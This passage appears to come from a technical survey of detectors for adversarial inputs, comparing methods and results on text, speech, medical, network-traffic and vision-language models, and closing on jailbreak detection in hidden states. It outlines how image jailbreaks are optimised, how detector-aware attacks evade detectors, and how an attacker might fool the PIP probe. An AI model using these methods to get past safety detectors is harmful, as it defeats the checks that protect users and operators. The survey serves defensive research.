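Tuck and Verma's control experiment supports the second explanation. When they masked 20 random words, the representation of attacked texts still moved 1.88 times as far as that of clean texts, compared with 1.93 times when they masked the words with the largest gradients. In a long review, the attacker would have left most of those random words unchanged, so the whole text seems to be less stable, not just the altered part.

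Random masking gave an average detection accuracy of 77.5%, 11 points below the gradient version. Choosing better words explains only part of that gap, because the gradient version also gave the detector the importance scores. For the two word-swapping attacks, ranking methods that found the altered words more reliably also detected attacks better (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.66). There was no such relation for DeepWordBug, which misspells words, so misspellings probably produce a different signal.

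Yin and colleagues tested closeness to the border directly. They let attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of at least 90%, or 70% on one dataset. The table shows the share of TextFooler attacks on SST-2 that each detector caught with a false positive rate of 10%:

| Signal | Ordinary attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% |
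| Density of clean texts with similar activations | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| Word frequency | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% |

Detecting attacks by low confidence alone worked as well as an activation-based detector, but both lost half their detections when the attack went further and made the classifier more confident. The results of the word-frequency detector hardly changed, because a rare word stays rare however confident the classifier is. Yin and colleagues' own method, ADDMU, combines the effect of dropout with the average loss of confidence when random words are masked.

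Yin and colleagues unfairly describe the weakened detectors as worse than random guessing because their F1 fell below 50. A detector that flagged 10% of texts at random would have an F1 of about 17, and the density detector's AUC was still 0.815.

They didn't test WDR, SHAP signatures or TextShield. WDR should work just as well for a single swapped word in a two-class task, however confident the wrong answer was, because masking that word leaves the original text minus one word. With several swaps, masking one leaves the others in place, and a confident wrong answer may not change.

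An attacker could exploit this by spreading the effect over many words. Mosca and colleagues expect such attacks but left detector-aware tests to future work. Attacks that rewrite whole sentences give some indication of the risk. Shen and colleagues found that these attacks cut TextShield's F1 to between 77 and 81 and WDR's to between 73 and 77, even though they didn't target the detectors.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that combine predictions from many random parts of a text. It guarantees how many altered words will be among those the explanation ranks as important, rather than testing against particular attacks. By default, it uses 10,000 random parts, each with 80% of the words dropped. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words.

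## The signals on sound, medical records and network traffic

Sound is more like images than text is. A recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, and an attacker can use a gradient to change all of them slightly. Medical records and summaries of network traffic are tables, where each column has a name and a limited range of values. Researchers have tried neuron activations on sound and Shapley values on tables, but they have run far fewer tests than on images.

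### One recipe for images, text and sound

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, tested one method on all three. Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) uses the activations of a network's dense layers, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. It works like this:

1. Attack the training data of the network that needs protection, and keep only the inputs that fool it.
2. Run the clean and attacked inputs through the network, and join the activations of all its dense layers into one list per input.
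3. Train a second network, the alarm model, to tell the clean lists from the attacked ones. It has hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 neurons.
4. Train a separate alarm model for each attack, and run them all alongside the protected network.

The image tests covered two MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and five attacks. For text, the researchers wrote their own attack on an LSTM, which replaces words in IMDb reviews with similar ones. For sound, they used DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. They attacked it with a method by Carlini and Wagner that makes it transcribe a clip as a sentence the attacker chooses. The clips came from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences.

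| Data | Attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Five | 0.975 to 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five | 0.727 to 0.855 |
| IMDb reviews | One | 0.960 |
| Common Voice | One | 0.820 |

A detector that flags every input has an F1 of 0.667 when half the inputs are adversarial, so these scores look better than they are. The 0.727 is for C&W images on a ResNet, where DLA caught 78% of attacked images and flagged 37% of clean ones. For text and sound, Sperl and colleagues report only the F1. The high score on text may also be partly due to their attack, which stops once the classifier's margin falls below a threshold. The altered reviews probably lie near the border between classes, and the alarm model may have learned to recognise that.

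Sperl and colleagues trained a new alarm model for every network and attack. For DeepSpeech, the sound network, they used an LSTM because clips of different lengths produce lists of activations of different lengths, which an alarm model built for images couldn't take as input. The tests therefore show that the method carries over from images to text and sound, but they don't show that a trained detector does.

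Alarm models transferred poorly between attacks on CIFAR-10. Those trained on FGSM, DeepFool, PGD or BIM were right only 56% to 59% of the time on C&W images, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on C&W were right 66% to 70% of the time on the other four attacks. Training one alarm model on every attack raised the average F1, but the published accuracy and F1 imply that this model falsely flagged about 34% of clean images on the ResNet and 56% on the other CIFAR-10 classifier. Sperl and colleagues' conclusion that DLA will most likely detect future attacks fits their MNIST results much better than their CIFAR-10 results.

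They also tried and failed to train an alarm model to recognise clean images that the classifier got wrong. They take this as evidence that attacks leave a distinctive pattern. But Katzir and Elovici's detector raised many of its false alarms on such images. The two results are compatible if DLA's alarm models learn traces of particular attacks, which would also explain the weak transfer to C&W.

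In the detector-aware test, the researchers ran the C&W attack against the classifier and the alarm model together. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and its changes were on average 62% larger (L2) than those needed to fool the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84% of the time, and the average change grew from 0.14 to 5.06. A change of 5.06 spread evenly over an image is about 23/255 per colour value, which would often be visible.

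The attack behind the CIFAR-10 result ran for at most 100 steps, compared with 3,000 on MNIST, so a longer search might well find smaller changes. DLA also missed 28% of ordinary C&W images on the same classifier, so an attacker could often evade it without a special attack. Sperl and colleagues ran no detector-aware test on text or sound.

### Activations in speech recognisers

A speech recogniser writes a sentence instead of choosing one of ten classes. A detector therefore can't compare a clip with clean clips of the same predicted class, as Mahalanobis distance does for images. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, avoid the problem by comparing each neuron with its own behaviour on clean clips in general:

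1. Run several hundred clean clips through the recogniser and record the activations of one layer.
2. For a new clip, find the share of clean clips that activate each neuron at least as strongly. This share is the neuron's p-value, and a low one means an unusually high activation.
3. Sort the p-values. For each k, take the k lowest and compute k · log(1/α), where α is the largest of them.
4. Flag the clip if the highest of these scores is above a threshold.

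On a clean clip, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 50 would be at or below 0.05, giving a score of 50 × log 20, or about 150. The highest score over all k would be about 368. If an attack pushed 200 neurons to 0.05 or below, the score would be 599. So the method can detect many slightly unusual neurons even if none stands out alone.

Akinwande and colleagues tested four layers in each of two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The attack on Lingvo hides its changes under louder sounds in the recording so that people can't hear them. LibriSpeech is a collection of recorded audiobooks.

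| Recogniser and clips | AUC, best layer | AUC, other layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.973 | 0.158, 0.283, 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.982 | 0.038, 0.527, 0.568 |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.755 | 0.479, 0.491, 0.571 |

An earlier detector, which checks whether the transcript of part of a clip agrees with the transcript of the whole, had AUCs of 0.936 and 0.930 on the two DeepSpeech tests. Subset scanning, the newer method, beats it only when applied to the right layer. That layer can't be identified from clean clips alone, so the method also needs some attacked clips. However, the best DeepSpeech layer was the same for both collections.

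The AUC of 0.038 means that attacked clips almost always looked more normal than clean ones. The score counts only unusually high activations, so the attack may have lowered activations in that layer. If so, a test that also counted unusually low ones might detect it well.

Liu and Ditzler, in *Detecting Adversarial Audio via Activation Quantization Error*, disturb the activations and watch the transcript. They run each clip through DeepSpeech twice, once normally and once with every activation rounded to a few levels, and compare the two transcripts with the character error rate:

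(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / length of the normal transcript.

A high rate suggests an attack. Using 100 clean clips and three attacks, Liu and Ditzler measured AUCs from 0.953 to 0.998. One of the attacks is designed to work when a loudspeaker plays the clip, and another needs no access to the recogniser's gradients. The AUC stayed above 0.95 even when they set up the detector with only ten clean clips and their attacked versions. But setting up the detector requires attacked clips, because they chose the threshold and the amount of rounding separately for each attack, from 81 combinations.

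This is the same idea as measuring an image classifier's response to dropout or noise. On images, thorough attacks sometimes made the wrong answer steadier than the answer for a clean image. All three sound attacks made the answer less steady than it was for clean audio, perhaps because the attacker has to control a whole sentence and a small disturbance can spoil any part of it.

Recognizing voice commands is closer to image classification, because the model picks one word from a short list. *LanCe* (Xu, Yu and Chen, 2019) records the average activations of the last convolutional layer for each word. It flags a command if the correlation between the command's activations and the average for the predicted word is below 0.89. It detected more than 92% of attacked commands for each of four attacks, while two rival methods averaged 89% and 74%. The paper gives no false positive rate.

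Xu and colleagues used a different signal for images than for sound. Their image detector finds the region that activates the network most and checks whether its fine detail looks like that of a natural object. They expected this to fail on sound, because converting a waveform into the recogniser's input leaves no pattern that a person could interpret.

Other sound detectors don't use hidden activations. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021), for example, adds noise to DeepSpeech's raw output scores before the software turns them into text. Tests that use saliency maps or Shapley values to detect attacked speech are hard to find, so almost all the evidence for sound is about activations, and most of it comes from DeepSpeech.

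None of these sound detectors was tested against an attacker who knew about the detector. Akinwande and colleagues argue that such an attack would be slow, because the inaudible attack on Lingvo already took about ten hours per clip. That delay would not deter an attacker who needs only one clip, though it might deter one who needs thousands.

### Shapley values on health records and X-rays

Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, tested the same signal on tables and images. They used three medical classifiers:

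- One predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will die (81% accurate).
- One predicts high blood pressure from 62 routine measurements and test results (73%).
- One looks for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays (82%).

The X-rays were attacked with PGD and C&W, and the records with LAVA, which changes as few entries as possible and avoids those that would make a medical expert suspicious. LAVA cut the two record classifiers' accuracy to 43% and 44%.

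The detectors use an approximate Shapley value for every input feature, whereas Fidel and colleagues' signatures use Shapley values for neurons. The supervised version is a small network trained on clean and attacked examples. The other versions use an autoencoder trained on Shapley values from clean examples, followed by a simple classifier that decides which reconstruction errors are too large. The better of the two autoencoders was variational, meaning it encodes each input as a range of possible codes instead of a single code.

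Watson and Al Moubayed compared these with ML-LOO and the density score from Feinman and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50. In the last two columns, the detector was trained on one X-ray attack and tested on the other.

| Detector | Intensive care | Blood pressure | X-rays, PGD | X-rays, C&W | PGD, then C&W | C&W, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
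| Shapley values, supervised | 77 | 81 | 99 | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| Shapley values, variational autoencoder | 66 | 53 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| Density | 67 | 67 | 83 | 84 | 72 | 66 |
| ML-LOO | not run | not run | 78 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The supervised detector was almost perfect on the familiar X-ray attack and close to guessing on the unfamiliar one. The autoencoder was less accurate but did equally well on both, as one would hope from a detector that learns mainly from clean data. On health records, it did no better than the density score, and for blood pressure it was barely better than guessing. Watson and Al Moubayed claim to beat earlier methods on every kind of data, which holds for the supervised detector. They also claim to detect unfamiliar attacks, which holds for the autoencoders on X-rays. They tested only one attack on records, and no single detector met both claims there.

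The researchers left ML-LOO out of their tests on medical records. They object to the compute it needs on inputs with many features, such as X-rays, but the blood-pressure data have only 62 features, so it would have needed little there.

Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the weaker results on medical records partly to the LAVA attack, which chooses its changes by their saliency and therefore disturbs the Shapley values less. Another possible reason is that many of the attacks failed. The classifiers still labelled more than 40% of the attacked records correctly, and if those records stayed in the test, the detector had to find changes that had little effect on the classifiers' answers.

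The autoencoders were also about 1.6 times as likely to misjudge an X-ray if the patient had an enlarged heart. Such X-rays made up 29% of the total but 40% of those misjudged. A hospital that sent flagged X-rays for review would delay sick patients more often than healthy ones. These results all concern classifiers, and the *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found little work on detecting attacks against models that outline organs or tumours.

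### Shapley values on network traffic

The detector in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* protects a classifier that separates harmless from malicious traffic between internet-connected devices. The data come from a test network of 105 devices and include 39 features for each connection, such as the number of packets, their average size and the time between them. The researchers compute a DeepSHAP value for every feature, train an autoencoder on the values for unaltered connections, and set the threshold so that about 1% of unaltered connections in a validation set exceed it.

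Their rival is an autoencoder of the same design that uses adversarial training instead of Shapley values. Each test had 10,000 unaltered and 10,000 attacked connections:

| Detector | False positives | FGSM caught | PGD caught | DeepFool caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.45% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2.65% | 89.8% | 92.1% | 66.5% |

These are among the best detection rates for any kind of data, and the detector had not trained on any of the attacks. But the researchers built the competing detector themselves and described it inconsistently, saying in one place that it trains on FGSM examples and in another that it trains only on clean data. They didn't compare Shapley values with activations, leave-one-out scores or PASA, which had also done well on network traffic.

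It's also unclear whether the 0.45% false positive rate covers harmless traffic. According to the method's description, the autoencoder learns from the Shapley values of unaltered malicious connections. Harmless connections should have quite different values, since the classifier labels them the opposite way. If the test set also contained only malicious connections, the 0.45% doesn't measure how often the method wrongly flags harmless ones, which make up most of the traffic on an ordinary network.

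Because the features have names, one can see which ones changed in importance. On a scale where the most important feature gets 1, FGSM raised the time between packets from 0.001 to 0.50, moving it from 33rd place to 2nd. PGD moved the feature that marks Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, from 37th to 10th. The published values for DeepFool match those for FGSM on all 39 features, which is very unlikely for two different attacks, so one set is probably a mistake.

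### Impossible values and visible changes

Telnet's rise suggests why detection was so easy. A feature that is almost always 0 in normal traffic gets a Shapley value near 0, because it hardly differs from the background data. FGSM and PGD can shift every feature, including those that never normally vary, and this can move their Shapley values away from 0. MNIST's black backgrounds may have helped ML-LOO in the same way.

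Real traffic can't change this way. A packet count can't be negative or fractional, and a connection either uses Telnet or doesn't. Features must also be consistent with each other. If ten packets average 100 bytes, the total must be 1,000 bytes, so an attack that raises the average to 108 without changing the total produces features for a connection that can't exist. The attacks in the traffic test limited the size of the change but didn't ensure that the result was possible. PASA's traffic test had the same weakness.

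A simple program that checks for impossible values might catch many of these attacks without Shapley values. Comparing Shapley values with this check would be more informative than comparing them with adversarial training, because they are useful only for attacks that the check misses.

A realistic attacker disguising malicious traffic can delay packets or pad them with extra data, but can't freely change the protocol or remove the packets that do the damage. The changes don't have to be small, because nobody looks at traffic as they would at a photograph. The attacker could double the time between packets if the attack still worked. An L∞ limit on every feature rules out this kind of change but allows changes the attacker couldn't make.

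These restrictions could make detection easier or harder. If the attacker can alter only three or four features, those few must change the model's answer by themselves, and their Shapley values may stand out. But an attacker who can make large changes can copy the timing and packet sizes of real harmless traffic, and the Shapley values might then look normal.

A diagnosis code in a health record is either present or absent, so an attack has to add or remove whole codes, much as an attack on text changes whole words. A doctor may also read the altered record. The LAVA attack accounts for both constraints, at least approximately. The Shapley detectors were 53% to 81% accurate against it, while the traffic detector was more than 99% accurate against attacks without such restrictions. The data, classifiers and detectors all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. Testing attacks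 with and without these restrictions on the same traffic classifier would show how much of the 99% depends on connections that could never occur.

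## The signals in vision-language and language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input. CLIP only scores how well the two match. Models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP pass the image to a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker can alter the image, the text or both.

### What changes when the output is an answer

Many image detectors, including those based on Mahalanobis distance and leave-one-out scores, need a fixed list of classes. A model that writes free text has none. One can choose a particular answer y, with tokens y₁ to y_m, and attribute its log-probability,

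log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

but every possible answer gives a different attribution. Each masked pixel or word also takes another pass through a model with billions of parameters.

Some attacks still aim for a wrong answer, but others are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to jailbreak a model with an image. The attacker picks some harmful text and adjusts the pixels to make the model as likely as possible to produce it. The attacker is often the user, so the image doesn't have to look normal to anyone. The paper lists 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 as typical limits on how much each pixel can change, along with no limit at all. Work on classifiers commonly uses 8/255.

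Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, consider detectors for image classifiers "not applicable" to large vision-language models, for three reasons. These models mix image and text across many layers, so it is hard to tell where an attack takes effect. Users can submit any kind of picture, whereas a detector for an ImageNet classifier only has to handle ImageNet photographs. And each pass takes a lot of compute, which rules out a method like ML-LOO that needs a thousand passes per small image. These are good reasons to expect the older detectors to work poorly on these models, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them.

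### Attention during an irrelevant question

PIP gets around the missing class by asking the same question about every image. It relies on attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token in a transformer draws on every other token. A layer has many such sets, called heads. The detector works like this:

1. Give the model the image and an unrelated yes/no question, such as "Is there a clock?"
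2. Record the attention from the first token of the answer to each of the 32 vectors that represent the image. In every layer, keep only the largest value among the heads. For InstructBLIP with a 32-layer language model, this gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers.
3. Ignore the answer itself, and give the numbers to a linear classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

Zhang and colleagues chose yes/no questions because clean images produced more regular attention patterns with them than with counting or open questions. Using a fixed question also means that only the image varies, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising suspicious text.

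The classifier was trained on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and on adversarial versions of them made using PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every row below uses this classifier unchanged. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Photographs | Attack | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | PGD, 8/255 | 96.5% | 1.0% |
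| COCO | PGD, 4/255 | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| COCO | PGD, 2/255 | 38.2% | 1.0% |
| COCO | C&W | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet | PGD, 8/255 | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | C&W | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | PGD on the image encoder alone | 100% | 10.0% |

The detector transferred well from PGD attacks to C&W attacks but missed most of the smallest changes. Detectors trained on large changes to images had the same problem.

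Zhang and colleagues also report 10% false positives on COCO for the attack on the image encoder, which they attribute to the unfamiliar attack. But false positives are clean images wrongly flagged as adversarial, so a new attack can't create more of them. The published figures for this test are identical to the ImageNet ones, which suggests a copying mistake. In a later test with three questions, the false positive rate on COCO was 1.2% for both attacks. The jump to 10% therefore seems to come from the new photographs. False positives on new photographs are a bigger problem in practice, because a public system constantly receives pictures unlike those in any training set.

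Asking three questions and flagging an image only if all three raised an alarm cut the ImageNet false positive rate to 5.7%, but also lowered the share of PGD images detected from 93.8% to 90.3%.

Much of the signal is concentrated in a few attention values, since a decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 values still caught 90% of the attacked COCO images, with a false positive rate of 15%. PIP also caught at least 98% of images from Attack-Bard, a set designed to fool commercial chatbots without access to their internals, but it wrongly flagged 4% to 11% of the clean originals, depending on the model.

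Each vision-language model needs its own classifier because the models differ in their number of layers and attention heads. Zhang and colleagues did not test PIP against attackers who knew about it. Attention values have gradients, so an attacker who knew PIP's probe question could try to keep the attention values for that question normal while changing the model's answer to another question.

### One direction in the hidden states

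NEARSIDE, the detector that Huang and colleagues built, reads activations directly. In a language model, the activations at one layer for one token form a vector called a hidden state. NEARSIDE takes the hidden state of the last input token in the last layer, which can depend on everything in the image and the text. If Eᵢ is this vector for the i-th benign input and E′ᵢ the vector for its attacked version, the average difference over n pairs is

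D = (1/n) Σ (E′ᵢ − Eᵢ).

A new input's score is the projection of its hidden state E onto this direction D, E · D / ‖D‖. The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs, benign and attacked together.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (1, 4) for benign inputs and (4, 8) for attacked ones. The difference between these averages, D, is (3, 4), which has length 5. Projected onto D, the averages score 3.8 and 8.8, and the threshold is their midpoint, 6.3. An input at (6, 2) scores 5.2 and passes as benign, although its first number is higher than the attacked average of 4.

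To test this, Huang and colleagues made 4,000 pairs of benign and attacked images for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another model that answers questions about images. Both images in a pair came with the same text. Each of the three test sets used harmful content from a different collection: HH-RLHF (conversations), D-corpus (derogatory sentences) or Harm-Data (harmful requests). A direction learned from one model can't be applied directly to another model's hidden states, so the researchers ran 5,000 benign inputs through both models, fitted a linear map between the two sets of hidden states, and used it to convert the direction. They used no attacked inputs from the target model. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

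| Test set | LLaVA, own direction | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4's direction | MiniGPT-4, own direction | MiniGPT-4, LLaVA's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.4 | 64.3 | 99.4 | 77.8 |
| D-corpus | 94.0 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Harm-Data | 71.0 | 74.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

Among these models, a trained detector has carried over from one network to another, which isn't possible for Fidel and colleagues' signatures. But it carried over much better one way than the other. When the detector used the direction taken from MiniGPT-4, it wrongly flagged 22% to 58% of LLaVA's benign inputs. Some of these errors may be due to the threshold, which also came from the source model.

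Thresholds were a problem even within one model. On Harm-Data, LLaVA's own direction detected only 43% of attacks. Huang and colleagues show that a lower threshold would have detected 87.6%, but they chose that threshold using the test data. The baseline they compare against, JailGuard, checks how the model's answers differ across several altered copies of the image. It was right only 46% to 58% of the time, so outperforming it is weak evidence for their method.

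It is also uncertain what the direction measures. Huang and colleagues interpret it as the shift from harmless to harmful behaviour, but it could equally be the effect of heavy pixel noise on a hidden state. Images from failed attacks would help to separate these explanations, because they contain the noise but don't produce a harmful answer. But the researchers removed such images, keeping a pair only if two judge models agreed that the benign image led to a harmless answer and the attacked image to a harmful one.

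### Distance and density in pretrained embeddings

CLIP converts images and texts into vectors called embeddings, and is trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then choosing the closest. Models such as ALBEF and TCL add a network that merges the image and text embeddings.

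*GAD-VLP* (2025) applied the older distance and density scores to these embeddings. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *GeoDetect*, using four scores: LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, and the average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings (k-NN). They call it uncertain whether signals from image-only models carry over, because aligning and merging images with text can change which clean inputs are neighbours. LID is computed from several layers, including the merged image-text layer in models that have one, while the other three scores use only the image encoder's output.

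The attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps. These are the AUCs on ImageNet:

| Model | What the attack targets | LID | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Image embedding | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Image and text together | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| ALBEF | Image embedding | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.968 |
| ALBEF | Image and text together | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.967 |
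| ALBEF | Merged embedding | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.814 | 0.668 |

The older detection scores work on these models, at least against ordinary attacks on the image embedding. They also work on a vision transformer. k-NN detected attacks on the transformer version of CLIP with an AUC of at least 0.995 when CLIP's task was to match photographs with captions.

The last row, an attack on the merged embedding, is the exception. This attack doesn't have to move the image embedding far, and k-NN did no better than chance against it. On the caption task with TCL, k-NN's AUC was 0.33 to 0.34, so it usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. LID did better, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. This supports a concern raised in PIP that when an attack can take effect in more places, a detector that reads only one of them can miss it.

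Hasanebrahimi and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the embedding space. Clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. On CLIP, attacked embeddings had more of their length in these low-variance directions than clean embeddings did, and the ten main directions from clean data reconstructed them less accurately. Wójcik and colleagues found something similar with autoencoders.

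The researchers also state a theorem. If clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface, and an attacked one is more than 3α away from it, then the attacked one is farther on average from a random clean embedding than a clean one is. The stated conditions don't seem to be enough. If clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, with α = 1, one at the end of the line is 50 away from the others on average. An attacked embedding 4 units above the middle is only about 26 away. The result needs a further assumption about how far clean embeddings spread along the surface. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, since k-NN uses only the closest neighbours.

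Against attackers who knew the detector, the picture changed. The attack tried to change the embedding while lowering the detector's score, though it had to use a different batch of clean images from the one the detector used. These are the AUCs for attacks on the image embedding, with captioned photographs from the Flickr30k collection:

| Model | k-NN, ordinary | k-NN, detector-aware | LID, ordinary | LID, detector-aware |
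|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP, transformer | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| TCL | 0.961 | 0.513 | 0.909 | 0.772 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust in this setting, but that is hard to accept for k-NN, whose scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.74 across all their comparisons. Near-perfect detection of every change within 8/255 would have been surprising anyway, because Tramèr's theorem implies that such a detector could be converted into a near-perfect classifier at 4/255.

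LID was more robust on COCO, where its AUC stayed above 0.83. However, in 5 of 20 comparisons, LID detected the detector-aware attack more easily than the ordinary one. Detector-aware attacks are designed to be harder to detect, so these may have been weak. All five cases involved ALBEF or TCL, for which the researchers had also changed the number of reference images between the two tests.

### Similarities to seventy prompts

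CLIP can compare an image with any text, not just the names of the classes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use this to build a detector:

1. Write 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.
2. Compute the similarity between the image's embedding and each prompt's embedding.
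3. Do the same for three slightly altered copies of the image (shifted, blurred or with different contrast, for example).
4. Reduce all of this to 43 numbers. They include the average and spread of the similarities within each group, how much closely related prompts disagree, how far the strongest groups are from their clean averages, and how much the similarities move in the altered copies.
5. Give the 43 numbers to a small network trained on clean and attacked images.

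An attack may make an image of a ship more similar to "dog" without giving it the similarity to other animals that an image of a real dog would have.

The tests covered three datasets, three versions of CLIP and five attacks. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was at least 0.91 in all 45 combinations. In the harder cross-attack test, the detector was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks.

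| Attack not in training | Lowest AUC | Average AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (a set of strong automated attacks) | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Momentum version of FGSM | 0.924 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| C&W | 0.904 | 0.945 | 0.987 |
| Flow | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.966 |

Flow is the most informative of these attacks because it warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel colours, and the detector still transferred to it quite well.

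Detection was easy on some of the datasets, though. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried detecting adversarial images from CLIP's confidence in its answer alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, this score beat the trained detector on four of the five attacks. On STL-10 it did much worse, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.91.

Like Shapley signatures, the 70 similarities add no information to the activations they are computed from, though they may make a pattern easier to learn. The altered copies do add information. At a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74% of PGD images using little more than the group statistics, 88% after adding the altered copies, and 93% with all the features. Much of the gain therefore comes from measuring the effect of a small change to the image, which PASA also does.

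For the detector-aware test, the researchers optimised a separate set of attacks against each detector, including four like those in GeoDetect:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, average AUC | STL-10, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| k-NN | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Response profiles | 0.793 | 0.838 |

Response profiles did best, but their AUC on CIFAR-10 was lower than the 0.99 or so they reached against the ordinary versions of the same attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't describe how the attack balanced fooling CLIP against avoiding detection, so it is hard to judge how much lower a determined attacker could push the AUC. The comparison also doesn't show that prompts are better than embeddings, because the response-profile detector had a trained network and three extra views of each image, and the other four detectors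 had neither. Training the same network on the raw embeddings of all four views would settle that question. The extra views are also why the detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for k-NN.

### Jailbreaks in hidden states

Word swaps against a text classifier are meant to change a sentence's label while preserving its meaning. Jailbreak prompts don't have this restriction, so they can wrap a forbidden request in a story, split it into pieces, or hide it in a picture of text. The request still has to reach the model in some form, and several detectors look for it in the model's hidden states.

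Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a detector without any jailbreaks at all:

1. Collect ordinary questions and openly harmful ones, each with a matching picture.
2. At every layer, train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of question apart from the hidden state. Keep the layers where it is at least 90% accurate.
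3. For a new input, list the probability of "harmful" at each of those layers.
4. Give the list to an autoencoder trained only on lists from ordinary questions, and flag the input if the reconstruction error is high.

On average, jailbreaks fell between ordinary and openly harmful questions. They looked less harmful than the plain request, but still looked somewhat harmful in the middle layers.

The test used five attacks: three disguised the request with altered text or pictures, and two added adversarial noise to an image. The safe questions came from the SEED-Bench benchmark in one run and the MM-Vet v2 benchmark in a second. The table gives the average AUC over the five attacks for each set of safe questions, SEED-Bench first. The competing methods are *HiddenDetect* (2025), which also uses hidden states, and GradSafe, which uses the gradients of selected model weights.

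| Model | Liang and colleagues | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.000, then 0.980 | 0.867, then 0.807 | 0.730, then 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.000, then 0.982 | 0.676, then 0.816 | 0.953, then 0.940 |
| CogVLM | 1.000, then 0.968 | 0.941, then 0.820 | 0.755, then 0.637 |

These are excellent results for a detector trained without any attacks. But every attacked input contained a harmful request and no safe input did, so a detector of harmful topics would score just as well as a detector of attacks. This hardly matters to a company that wants to refuse harmful requests, but it makes the results weak evidence that attacks themselves produce a detectable signal. PIP and NEARSIDE provide better evidence, because they compare images while keeping the text the same.

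Changing the safe questions also affected every detector in the table, and Liang and colleagues' lowest single AUC fell from 0.9997 to 0.891. They acknowledge that future attacks might manipulate the hidden states directly, but did not test such an attack.

Text-only models show similar patterns. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, studied eight language models, including one (Mamba) that isn't a transformer. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states or the outputs of the attention heads into a three-dimensional block X, indexed by prompt, token position and neuron. They then approximated the block as a sum of R simple patterns,

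X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ,

where ∘ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. The vectors aᵣ give R numbers for each prompt, and a small classifier uses these to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

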